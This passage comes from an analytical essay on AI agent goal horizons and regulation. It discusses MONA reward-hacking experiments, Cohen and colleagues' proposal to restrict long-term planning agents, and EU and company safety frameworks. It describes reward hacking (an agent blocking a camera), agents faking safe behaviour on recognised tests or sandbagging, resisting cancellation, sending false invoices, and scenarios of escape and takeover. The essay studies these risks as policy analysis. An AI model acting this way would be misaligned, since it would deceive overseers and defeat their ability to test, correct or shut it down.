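The third setting was a small grid in which an agent pushes blocks into a hole. Each block earns 1 point and each step costs 0.01. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in, but the agent can block its view with one block and then push both in. If the intended solution took 10 steps, it would earn 0.90 points, while blocking the camera would earn 1.70 if it took 30 steps. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. The agent behaved as intended with a horizon of one step, but blocked the camera when the horizon was long enough. The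 task was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the horizon of the training objective can matter independently of the length of the task.

The approval must not depend on real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions of a separate, frozen model in the loan task, the agent learned to signal nationality to that model, and the hacking came back. But the approval can be quite inaccurate. In the grid, even with very noisy approval, the agent did well without cheating at some horizon.

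MONA partly supports Christiano's side of the debate by showing that an agent can learn to do something useful for a later step without any reward from that step, because somebody else has judged what will be useful. But the language-model tasks had only two steps, so the experiments are weak evidence about a task with 2,000. They also didn't test what the agents wanted, only how they behaved. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue hacks that its training never encouraged. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that just returns the answers the tests expect.

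The method also has a drawback. An agent trained this way will struggle to find strategies that its overseer can't appreciate in advance, such as AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. If Soares is right about very hard tasks, this drawback will be greatest on those tasks.

### Drive that lasts from one task to the next

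Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *Artificial Id* that the important difference between agents is whether a drive persists across tasks, not how long any task takes. "Drive" here means whatever determines whether the system continues, stops or changes what it is doing. An agent may work for days on one assigned objective and then end, while another may carry a changing drive from task to task, which influences what it takes up next. Shkolnikov proposes building this drive as a separate component, the "id", which would direct a language model that does the reasoning.

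His experiment shows that something like drive can arise in a very simple system. A controller, which is a program with 20 adjustable numbers, moves a simulated bacterium around a dish. No controller is instructed to look for food, but each has a limited lifetime that runs down 20 times more slowly near it. When a controller expires, a slightly altered copy of a surviving one takes over the body.

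In one version of the dish, the evolved populations spent 68%, 74% and 86% of their time near food in three runs, while a controller that pushed constantly in one direction spent at most 41%. Shkolnikov then swapped left and right in the food sensor. Populations that could no longer change fell to less than 1% of their time near food, while those that kept evolving recovered to above 41% in all three runs.

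By Soares's definition, the evolving population wants food a little, since it finds its way back after an obstacle. It couldn't do any long task, so this sort of wanting doesn't require the ability to do one. But the population adapted across generations, no single controller learned anything, and Shkolnikov did not test whether a drive would persist across tasks. The complete design, with a language model attached, is also untested. Distinguishing long tasks from lasting drives is still useful, because developers could deliberately add a lasting drive to an agent without waiting to see whether one emerges from training on long tasks.

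### What day-long tasks have shown so far

Agents now complete some tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, and they get past many obstacles on the way. They want to finish in the behaviourist sense, so Soares was right that progress on long tasks would bring more of this behaviour.

The same evidence fits Christiano's view at least as well. Claude will work on a proof, run a shop or write a compiler, depending on the prompt. Some of the persistence comes from outside the model, as when a harness restarts an agent that has stopped too early. When agents told only to make money sent out false invoices, the instruction was enough to explain their goal. Success at day-long tasks is therefore evidence that an AI doesn't need a lasting goal of its own to do them, although it doesn't rule out that some agents have one. METR's time horizons can't settle whether they do, since each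 run starts afresh and ends with the task.

Other observations would be more informative:

- **A change of target.** Halfway through a long job, the user replaces the objective with an incompatible one. An agent that only serves the current request should switch completely, while one attached to the old objective might keep working towards it.
- **A cancelled task.** The user stops the job just before it is finished, when the agent could easily carry on. If Soares is right about shutdown, models that are better at long tasks should resist more often, even when their instructions don't tell them to finish at all costs.
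- **A chance to prepare for later.** In several unrelated tasks, the agent can give up a little of its score to keep a password or influence its own retraining. An agent whose goals end with each task has no reason to pay that price.
- **A different harness.** If the resistance disappears when someone deletes the saved plan, it came from the combination of model and harness. If the same resistance appears in every harness, the model is the likelier source.

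Resistance in such tests would be more informative than good behaviour, because a scheming model that recognised the test would accept the cancellation and wait. So researchers would also need evidence from the model's internals, or situations it doesn't recognise as tests.

The clearest test would compare two models that are equally good at day-long tasks, one trained on final outcomes and the other on approval of each step, as in MONA. If both resisted cancellation equally, that would support Soares's view that the danger comes with the ability itself. If only the outcome-trained model resisted, the likelier cause would be how far into the future its training rewarded results, which developers can change.

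## The proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, proposes that governments restrict AI systems according to how far ahead they plan. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, wrote it with four co-authors, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper argues that developers should not be allowed to build "long-term planning agents" (LTPAs) above a certain level of capability, because nobody can safely find out whether such an agent would escape human control.

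### What the definition requires

Cohen discussed the proposal in September 2024 on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, an American policy group. His interviewer gave the definition of an LTPA as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon".

An agent can meet this definition without being very capable, as the forestry program with the eighty-year objective arguably does. Cohen accepts that an LTPA need not be dangerous, and says some possible ones would be "not only benign but magnificent". His proposed ban therefore covers only LTPAs that could escape human control and take over infrastructure.

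A planner that works towards whatever goal its user gives it is also an LTPA if that goal is distant enough, so a regulator can apply the definition without deciding whether success at long tasks gives an AI lasting goals of its own.

Cohen's central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning on long-run reward. He argues that a sufficiently capable agent would do best by seizing the mechanism that delivers its reward and setting the reward to its maximum. After that, anyone who might switch it off would threaten its future reward. He assumes that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, gathers information rationally, loses little by experimenting with its own inputs, and doesn't rule out in advance that tampering would increase its reward. He also assumes that a takeover is possible.

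The assumption about tampering is probably the easiest to doubt. Cohen notes that many people would refuse a machine that gave them pleasant experiences, and a model trained largely on human text might share that reluctance. The argument is stronger for a pure reward maximiser.

### Why a passed test may show little

If we test whether an agent would escape by giving it a real chance, it may succeed. We could instead give it a fake chance, such as a simulated network with an unguarded exit, but this works only if the agent believes the network is real. An agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave, since it has to pass before anyone will deploy it.

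Cohen expects such tricks to work for a while and then fail. Researchers could publish "hundreds of papers" showing that a trick works on the best agents of the day, but those results would not apply to the first agent that recognized the trick.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that an agent would escape if it could. A test with a fake exit catches 90% of such agents when they don't recognise the test, and harmless agents always pass. If no agent recognises the test, passing it lowers the chance that an agent is escape-prone from 10% to about 1%. If escape-prone agents recognise the test nine times in ten and then behave, passing it lowers that chance only to about 9%.

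A failed test is still informative. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concluded in a December 2024 report that evaluations can establish a minimum level of capability but can't ensure safety by themselves. Russell also treats bad results as evidence. He said in Paris in February 2026 that AI systems' behaviour and test results were giving "flashing warning signals" that should prompt policymakers to act, according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026).

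The argument is also mainly about what an agent would choose to do. Testers can find out whether an agent can break out of a security system by testing it on a copy. The agent might deliberately do badly, but if it succeeds, the testers know it has the ability.

### What regulators would do

The proposal's central rule is that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs", as quoted in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked. The proposal also includes strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents, and mandatory reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues for reporting in general because reducing the risks requires reliable and up-to-date information.

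In the interview, Cohen describes roughly this procedure:

1. Write the definition of an LTPA into law.
2. List the capabilities that would let an agent escape human control.
3. Estimate what resources and what kind of training would produce an agent with those capabilities.
4. Prohibit LTPAs at or above that level, but exempt systems that purely imitate people.
5. Relax the rules once researchers can verify that a capable LTPA would be safe.

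He would extend the rules abroad through treaties with verification, or by restricting other countries' access to the necessary hardware. As smaller first steps, he suggests export controls and more openness about companies' safety tests.

The third step replaces a test of the finished agent with an estimate of the resources used to develop it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the rule that a system counts as "dangerously capable" if its developers used enough resources for it to "potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". Because of the word "potentially", a developer couldn't get permission by showing a low test score. This makes sense if agents can fake their scores, but the decision then depends heavily on the estimate of resources.

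Osogami points out that Cohen and colleagues don't say how much is enough, and that their only specific criterion is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In the interview, Cohen calls compute a crude measure and mentions thresholds from "10 to the 20 something" operations to perhaps "10 to the 30 something".

### Three systems under the definition

An agent that runs a chain of warehouses and is trained with rewards for profit over five years would clearly meet the definition of a long-term planning agent (LTPA), because its training makes it prefer plans with better long-run results. Whether the ban applies to it depends on how capable it is. A program with the same objective that could only choose how many boxes to order would also be an LTPA, but regulators could ignore it.

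A language model running in a harness for a week to build an online shop is harder to classify. In 2024, Cohen called language models an "unholy hybrid" because they were technically reinforcement learners but owed most of their strength to imitating human text. Reinforcement learning on long tasks has since brought them closer to his central example. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that even without this training, a harness can make a model goal-directed by putting the goal into every prompt.

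Whether an agent fits the definition also depends on how its harness chooses actions. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) distinguishes agents that take whichever step looks best now from agents that evaluate where each step would lead. Only the second kind clearly fits the definition. Suppose one payment system takes an hour to install but can't handle refunds, while another takes a day and can. An agent that scores only the next step may choose the first, while one that compares the finished shops will choose the second.

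The definition therefore covers the shop-building agent if a week counts as long and if its training or its harness makes it compare plans by their expected results. An agent that reliably finishes such projects probably makes these comparisons, but a regulator would have to inspect both the training and the harness to confirm it. The law would also have to define who built the LTPA, because the company that trained the model may have had no role in building the customer's harness.

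The definition doesn't cover a monitoring service that checks a website every minute for ten years and alerts an engineer when the site goes down, because the service never compares plans. If the engineers changed it to schedule repairs in a way that minimises outages over the next year, it would become an LTPA without running any longer.

### Planning that nobody designed

The definition applies to algorithms "designed" to plan, but planning might emerge from training meant for something else. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI that only answers questions and maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions. It could improve that accuracy by making the world more predictable through its influence on the people who act on its answers.

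The best way to judge an agent's design is by what its training rewards, whatever the developer intended. A system rewarded for long-term accuracy has a long-run objective even if it only answers questions, and an inspector could find that objective in the training code. This test would miss a model that learned a distant goal from short-run rewards, so a definition based on it can't be the only safeguard.

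Cohen's exemption for imitation raises a related problem. He accepts that a model may need superhuman abilities internally to predict human writing, but thinks its output would be no better at advancing a goal than what a person would write. However, Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, note that these models imitate nearly all human writers at once, and that millions of copies could use tools and exchange information much faster than people.

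Both claims may be true, since each copy could write at a human level while a million of them together accomplished far more than any human organisation. The exemption is therefore reasonable for a single imitator but much less so for a large group of copies. It should also lapse if someone retrains the model towards another objective, which Cohen thinks might unlock its hidden abilities.

### Where "long" begins

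Five years is clearly a long horizon and five seconds isn't, even without an exact boundary. But developers would need to know where the law applies, and a simple numerical threshold would be easy to evade. If the law covered horizons of 30 days or more, a developer could choose a discount factor with an effective horizon of 29 days, and about 36% of the total weight would still fall on rewards after day 30 (e^(−30/29)).

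A regulator could instead require that reward after the cutoff not count at all. Cohen's design for a "boxed myopic" agent does something like this. The agent talks to a person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the reward within the current episode. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens, so nothing the agent causes outside can affect that reward. This is true whether the conversation lasts an hour or a month. Cohen admits that an agent cut off like this can't interact with the economy very often.

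Bengio and colleagues expect that any plan for taking control of humanity would be complex and take a long time, which supports restricting long-range planning. But an agent might copy itself to an outside server within minutes. A limit on planning would make that escape harder to exploit but would not necessarily prevent it.

### Resource thresholds that go out of date

Osogami agrees that training compute predicts the abilities of most existing language models fairly well because they share a similar architecture. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of training tokens, then by six. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives about 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

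He objects that this figure leaves out computation during use, which gives agents much of their reasoning ability. Better training methods also weaken any fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 6 × 10²⁴ after four years to keep covering the same systems.

Cohen and colleagues' rule partly addresses this because it ties the threshold to dangerous capabilities, so regulators could lower the threshold without changing the principle. But regulators would need to know what the newest methods can do, and the companies usually find out first, which makes the reporting requirement more important. Counting computation during use toward the total would be difficult, since agents can run in parallel, reuse stored results or retrain themselves on solutions they found earlier.

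Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. The count could include only actions that affect the outside world. If experience shows that every sequence of up to 999 actions carries very low risk, regulators could allow 1,000. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit and the evidence for that limit.

This avoids the problem of estimating compute, but testing remains difficult. Osogami himself warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date it has chosen in advance. If an agent planned to cause harm at action 1,000, its first 999 actions would be harmless, and testers could mistake them for evidence that the next one was safe.

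### Useful agents inside the ban

Cohen says there will "absolutely" be false positives and doubts that anyone can draw a very tight boundary around the dangerous agents. A ban might block an agent that could have managed a power grid for decades without trouble. He replies that waiting for a precise boundary would mean regulating too late, and that better research would allow more exceptions. That is a good reason for a temporary ban if the danger is as great as he thinks. But if passing a test is little evidence that an agent is safe, the exceptions will depend on new theory, and nobody knows how long that will take to develop.

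Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. It could replace some of the benefits lost by restricting long-term planning agents. They argue that loss of control requires intelligence, the means to act and goal-directedness together, so removing any one of these would prevent most of the danger. They acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. A harness could automate this, so Scientist AI would still need rules about what people connect to it.

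### Planning or observed ability

The choice of criterion changes which systems a regulator would catch.

| System | Planning definition | Osogami's limit on actions | Observed ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse agent trained on five-year profit | Covers it | Covers it if it acts alone past the limit | Depends on its test results |
| Language model that builds a shop in a week | Covers it if it compares plans and a week is long | Covers it unless a person steps in often enough | Covers it if the threshold is a week's project |
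| Monitoring service | Doesn't cover it | May cover it, if alerts count as actions | Doesn't cover it |

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a later paper by one member of the original group, instead defines agents by their "technical capacity to autonomously plan and execute complex tasks" with limited human involvement. The paper covers more than loss of control, including who should pay when an agent causes harm. A customer-service agent that misstates a refund policy can do damage without any long-term objective, so the LTPA definition would be too narrow for that purpose.

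In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) argue that tests of task completion confuse intelligence with agency. They propose measuring how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. Simple classifiers called probes would estimate these properties from the model's internal activity, and an operator could then adjust that activity to reduce them. Probes might be harder for an agent to fool than tests of its behaviour. But the proposal still needs experimental validation, so regulators can't yet rely on it.

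The planning definition is more useful to a regulator for decisions made before training, when the model has no abilities to observe yet. The developer already knows what the training will reward, how far ahead those rewards will extend, and how much compute it will use. Inspectors can check these facts more easily than a model's goals, so the law should refer to them directly.

Once a system exists, observed ability is the better main criterion. It applies to the model and harness together and identifies dangerous systems whose planning ability nobody designed. A high test score should be enough to restrict any system, but a low score shouldn't exempt a system trained on distant rewards, because the system may have failed on purpose.

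## Which properties trigger duties in the EU AI Act and company safety frameworks

The EU's AI Act and the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic refer to autonomy, long tasks and self-improvement, but these properties alone rarely trigger a duty. None of these documents imposes the ban on long-term planning agents that Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2024.

Suppose a small company builds an agent from a leading AI model and its own harness. The agent maintains the company's software for a week with nobody watching, writes down what it has learned, and reads those notes at the start of its next run. The model's weights stay the same. The duties of the company and the model's developer depend mostly on other facts, such as how much computing power went into training the model and what the agent has access to.

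### Autonomy and adaptiveness in the EU's definition

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies only to "AI systems". Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an AI system works with some autonomy, though the amount can differ from one system to another, and it "may exhibit adaptiveness" once it is in use. The system must also infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

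The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require an AI system to have some autonomy, but not much. A program that waits for a person to enter data and then produces a recommendation by itself has enough. Only systems that work solely under full manual control have too little. The week-long agent therefore meets this condition, and would do so even if a person had to approve every command.

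Adaptiveness means self-learning that changes a system's behavior while in use, so the same input may produce a different result. The agent seems to be adaptive too, because last week's notes can change how it handles an identical bug report this week. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" be adaptive but doesn't have to be, so the Act would also apply to the agent without the notes. The European Commission calls autonomy and adaptiveness distinct but closely related, which matches the separation between autonomy and self-evolution.

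This definition determines whether the Act applies, and even a spam filter can meet it. It refers to a system's explicit or implicit objectives but sets no condition on how far into the future they reach. The degree of autonomy matters more after a system has met the definition. For example, the European Commission's guidelines treat it as important when a provider designs human oversight for high-risk uses. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

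### How the EU treats the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". This risk has to come from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 took about 4 × 10²⁵.

The chairs who drafted the EU's code of practice on systemic risk assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They warned that the threshold, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, might soon stop serving its purpose.

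Neither a week of unattended work nor the agent's notes add to the model's training compute. The duties fall on the model's developer, and the small company's harness doesn't change whether the model passed the threshold in training. The rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled began a year later, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Companies can follow the code or show in another way that they comply.

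The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), comes much closer to separating the properties. It lists possible sources of systemic risk under capabilities, propensities (what a model tends to do) and affordances (what its circumstances let it do).

| Property | Closest entry in the code |
|---|---|
| Task horizon | Capabilities of "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" |
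| Autonomy as an ability | Capabilities "to operate autonomously" |
| Autonomy as a permission | The level of human oversight, listed as an affordance |
| Self-evolution | Learning new tasks adaptively and, in a separate entry, self-replicating, self-improving or modifying its own implementation environment |
| Running time | None |
| Goal horizon | None, though one propensity is harmful resistance to having its goals modified |

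Autonomy appears twice, once for what the model can do and once for how closely people oversee it. This sensibly handles the dispute over whether autonomy is an ability or a permission, because a developer has to consider both. Automating AI research has its own entry, so a developer must consider a model that speeds up research even if it never modifies itself.

A developer that signs the code agrees to consider these entries when it identifies risks, then to analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce them where necessary. None of the entries is a ban. The developer must always consider the risk of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists self-improvement as a possible cause of loss of control, but not long-horizon planning, which was central to Cohen's argument.

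The developer must also document how its model fits into larger systems, but only as far as it knows. If the small company never tells the developer about its week-long agent, the developer may have no record of the harness that lets the agent run that long.

### How OpenAI split "model autonomy"

OpenAI's original framework had one category called "Model Autonomy". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dated 15 April 2025, replaced it with three:

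- **AI self-improvement** is the ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.
- **Long-range autonomy** is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient to cause severe harm, for instance through a cyberattack.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation** is the ability to survive, make copies, resist shutdown, gain resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm.

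OpenAI made only self-improvement a "tracked" category, which means it tests for it before deployment and sets thresholds that require safeguards. A tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI thought self-improvement could lead to a rapid, hard-to-track rise in AI capabilities. The other two are "research" categories because OpenAI considered their threat models too immature for tracking. It is still working out how the harm might happen and how to measure it, and it used different tests for these two than for self-improvement.

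OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten security. A model reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of a generation taking four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. OpenAI must then stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

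This is quite different from self-evolution. A frozen model that made OpenAI's researchers much faster could reach High without changing itself. The week-long agent's notes count here only if they help with AI research, and a Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements don't count if they only make it better at coding exercises.

Long-range autonomy combines task horizon with autonomy, and its consequences depend on what else the model can do. If a model has it and also reaches High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against a misaligned model. The company warns that a model with both long-range autonomy and strong hacking skills might get around its sandbox and monitoring, weakening protection against every other risk. An agent that only maintains a website for a week does not raise this concern.

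Running time matters only indirectly. One argument OpenAI may use in such a report is that, by design, the model lacks the permissions it would need to cause harm or cannot persist long enough to do so.

### Astra and OpenAI's newer rules

On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time. The category was cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". This threshold therefore combines autonomy with a dangerous skill, and autonomy alone would not meet it.

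*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the Critical level. On 18 November, OpenAI published safeguards for the research, internal use and external release stages. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

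OpenAI also has a second document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides loss of control into three tiers:

| Tier | Ability at tasks | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks of many steps, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted |
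| 2 | Roughly equals an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many ways of detecting it |
| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and can operate autonomously for "extended, sustained periods of time" | Monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |

Tier 3 makes long unattended operation part of a threshold but doesn't specify a duration. This condition seems to add little, because an agent that beats the best experts at most complex projects, and that nobody can reliably monitor, would be dangerous even if each run lasted only an hour.

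The tiers also leave gaps because each describes two abilities that needn't develop together. A model with expert-level skill but little ability to deceive meets half of the Tier 2 description. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, apart from the risks of self-improvement.

The two documents also define severe harm differently. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's document for regulators includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An agent that caused $5 billion in damage would count only under the document for regulators.

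### From two-to-eight-hour tasks to the pace of research at Anthropic

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, set a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. The company committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Its tests for autonomy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

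Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), effective 15 October 2024, turned the original autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint", which a model would reach by autonomously performing "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks". Reaching it would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Instead, Anthropic would test for more serious abilities and specify safeguards for them, and it aimed to have met, or nearly met, a higher security standard by then. The company explained that it had chosen the original threshold while still learning what the threats were, and no longer thought that autonomy at that level required the higher standard.

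The hours in the checkpoint measure how long the tasks take people, as in METR's time horizon, so running for a week would not show that an agent had reached it. The checkpoint also doesn't specify a success rate. According to METR's fitted curve, Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed at about 75% of two-hour tasks and 56% of eight-hour tasks, so it would pass if the required rate were 50% but not if it were 80%.

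The 2024 policy also added a threshold for AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. In March 2025 Anthropic made these two separate levels with different safeguards. In February 2026 it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, AI R&D-4, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked (Anthropic, 2026).

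Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the industry. The company's reason was that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. A model now crosses the threshold for automated research in either of two ways:

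1. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
2. AI progress runs at double its expected rate, and at double the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

"Double" here means two years of progress in one, not that researchers get twice as much done. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years in one would be a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times.

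Anthropic clarified this point in April and revised the threshold again in July, to settle what happens if AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI research tools doubled it, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The second condition wouldn't apply, even though AI had become very important to research. Anthropic argues the trend might well continue in this case without accelerating. The company admits the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

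It is hard to tell from METR's October estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic whether the threshold has been met. The estimate falls almost exactly on the threshold, with plausible values well to either side, and it concerned well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole.

Two other provisions depend on how people use a model. Anthropic must include a model in its regular risk reports if it deploys the model internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A separate threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge.

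### The week-long agent under each text

The table assumes that the small company's agent uses a model from whichever developer's framework applies.

| Text | Does the unattended week matter? | Do the saved lessons matter? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, definition | No, a one-minute run would also qualify | No, adaptiveness is optional | The Act applies, and further duties depend on the use |
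| AI Act, systemic risk | No | No | The model's developer has duties if the model is among the most capable |
| EU code of practice | Yes, because it shows little human oversight | Yes, as adaptive learning and perhaps self-improvement | A developer that signed must consider both as sources of risk |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Only if the model could also cause severe harm alone | Only if they speed up AI research | Possibly a safeguards report |
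| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Only with superhuman skill and stealth | Not by themselves | OpenAI must reduce the risk or withhold the model if the risk is too high |
| Anthropic, 2024 | No, the length of the task for a person counts | No | Further tests if the model reaches the checkpoint |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Only with sensitive access or in large-scale research | Only if AI progress accelerates | Possibly a place in a risk report |

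The small company has few duties beyond whatever the AI Act requires for its particular use. But if Anthropic runs thousands of copies of the same agent to do its own AI research without supervision, the model must appear in a risk report, even though its weights, time horizon and the length of each run are unchanged.

If the small company instead starts approving every command, the Act's definition still covers the agent, but the agent's level of human oversight under the code changes. Deleting the notes after each run would remove the self-evolution but would not change the result under either company's framework.

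### Ability, permission, self-modification or effects

The EU AI Act and company safety frameworks base duties mainly on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that every company policy it studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, for abilities such as autonomous replication or automated research. A developer can test for these abilities before release, when the model hasn't yet harmed anyone and its uses are still unknown. Permissions are a weaker basis at that stage because users can change them in seconds and anyone who steals the weights can ignore them.

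But how well an ability threshold works depends on the tests behind it. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's ability, because better harnesses keep getting better results from the same model. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, points out that outside evaluators had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the companies profit from continuing. It also objects that OpenAI never defines a "superhuman" research scientist. These are good objections, and Anthropic's subjective judgements show that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

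One argument for basing duties on permissions is that an agent has to reach something before it can damage it. Suppose one company gives a very strong model read-only access to its accounts, while another lets a much weaker model pay invoices. A rule based on ability would place duties on the first company but not the second, where money is far more likely to go missing. Permissions are also easy to inspect, since an auditor can list an agent's credentials without judging how capable it is. And a company can withdraw them at once if something goes wrong.

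However, permissions protect people only if the agent can't get around them, so Astra's hacking ability matters even to a company that would never ask it to hack anything. Enforcement also costs money. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

Self-modification is a good trigger for a different reason: it makes old evidence unreliable. If an agent passes its safety tests in January and then rewrites its instructions every week, by December the results describe a version about 50 changes old. Gemini's note about "semantic mocking" showed that even a few lines of saved text can spread a fault from one task to another.

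Self-modification is a poor general measure of danger. It would cover an agent that notes which date format a customer prefers, but miss most of the acceleration at Anthropic. It would be more useful as a reason to retest a system than to restrict it. A regulator could exempt trivial notes and require new tests when an agent changes its own tools, permissions or safety instructions.

Triggers based on measured effects avoid many of these problems because they apply whatever the cause. A doubling in the speed of AI research counts whether it comes from one brilliant model, a better harness or a thousand mediocre agents. A model can deliberately fail a test of its research skills, but it can't easily hide a company-wide acceleration that it is causing.

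A threshold based on effects can only be confirmed late. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months. At four weeks per generation, the company would have produced about three new generations in three months before it could be sure it had met the condition. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman researcher. The level of the threshold also matters. A company whose progress had tripled because of AI would exceed Anthropic's threshold of a twofold speedup but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold one.

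Which trigger works best depends largely on who has the duty. A model's developer can test its abilities but often can't see what customers connect it to. A small company that uses an agent knows which passwords the agent has, but it could hardly test whether the model can break out of a secure system. Only the AI companies have the internal data needed to measure how much AI speeds up their research, and outsiders have to rely on redacted reports. If a rule put all of these duties on one party, that party would lack some of the information it needed to meet them.
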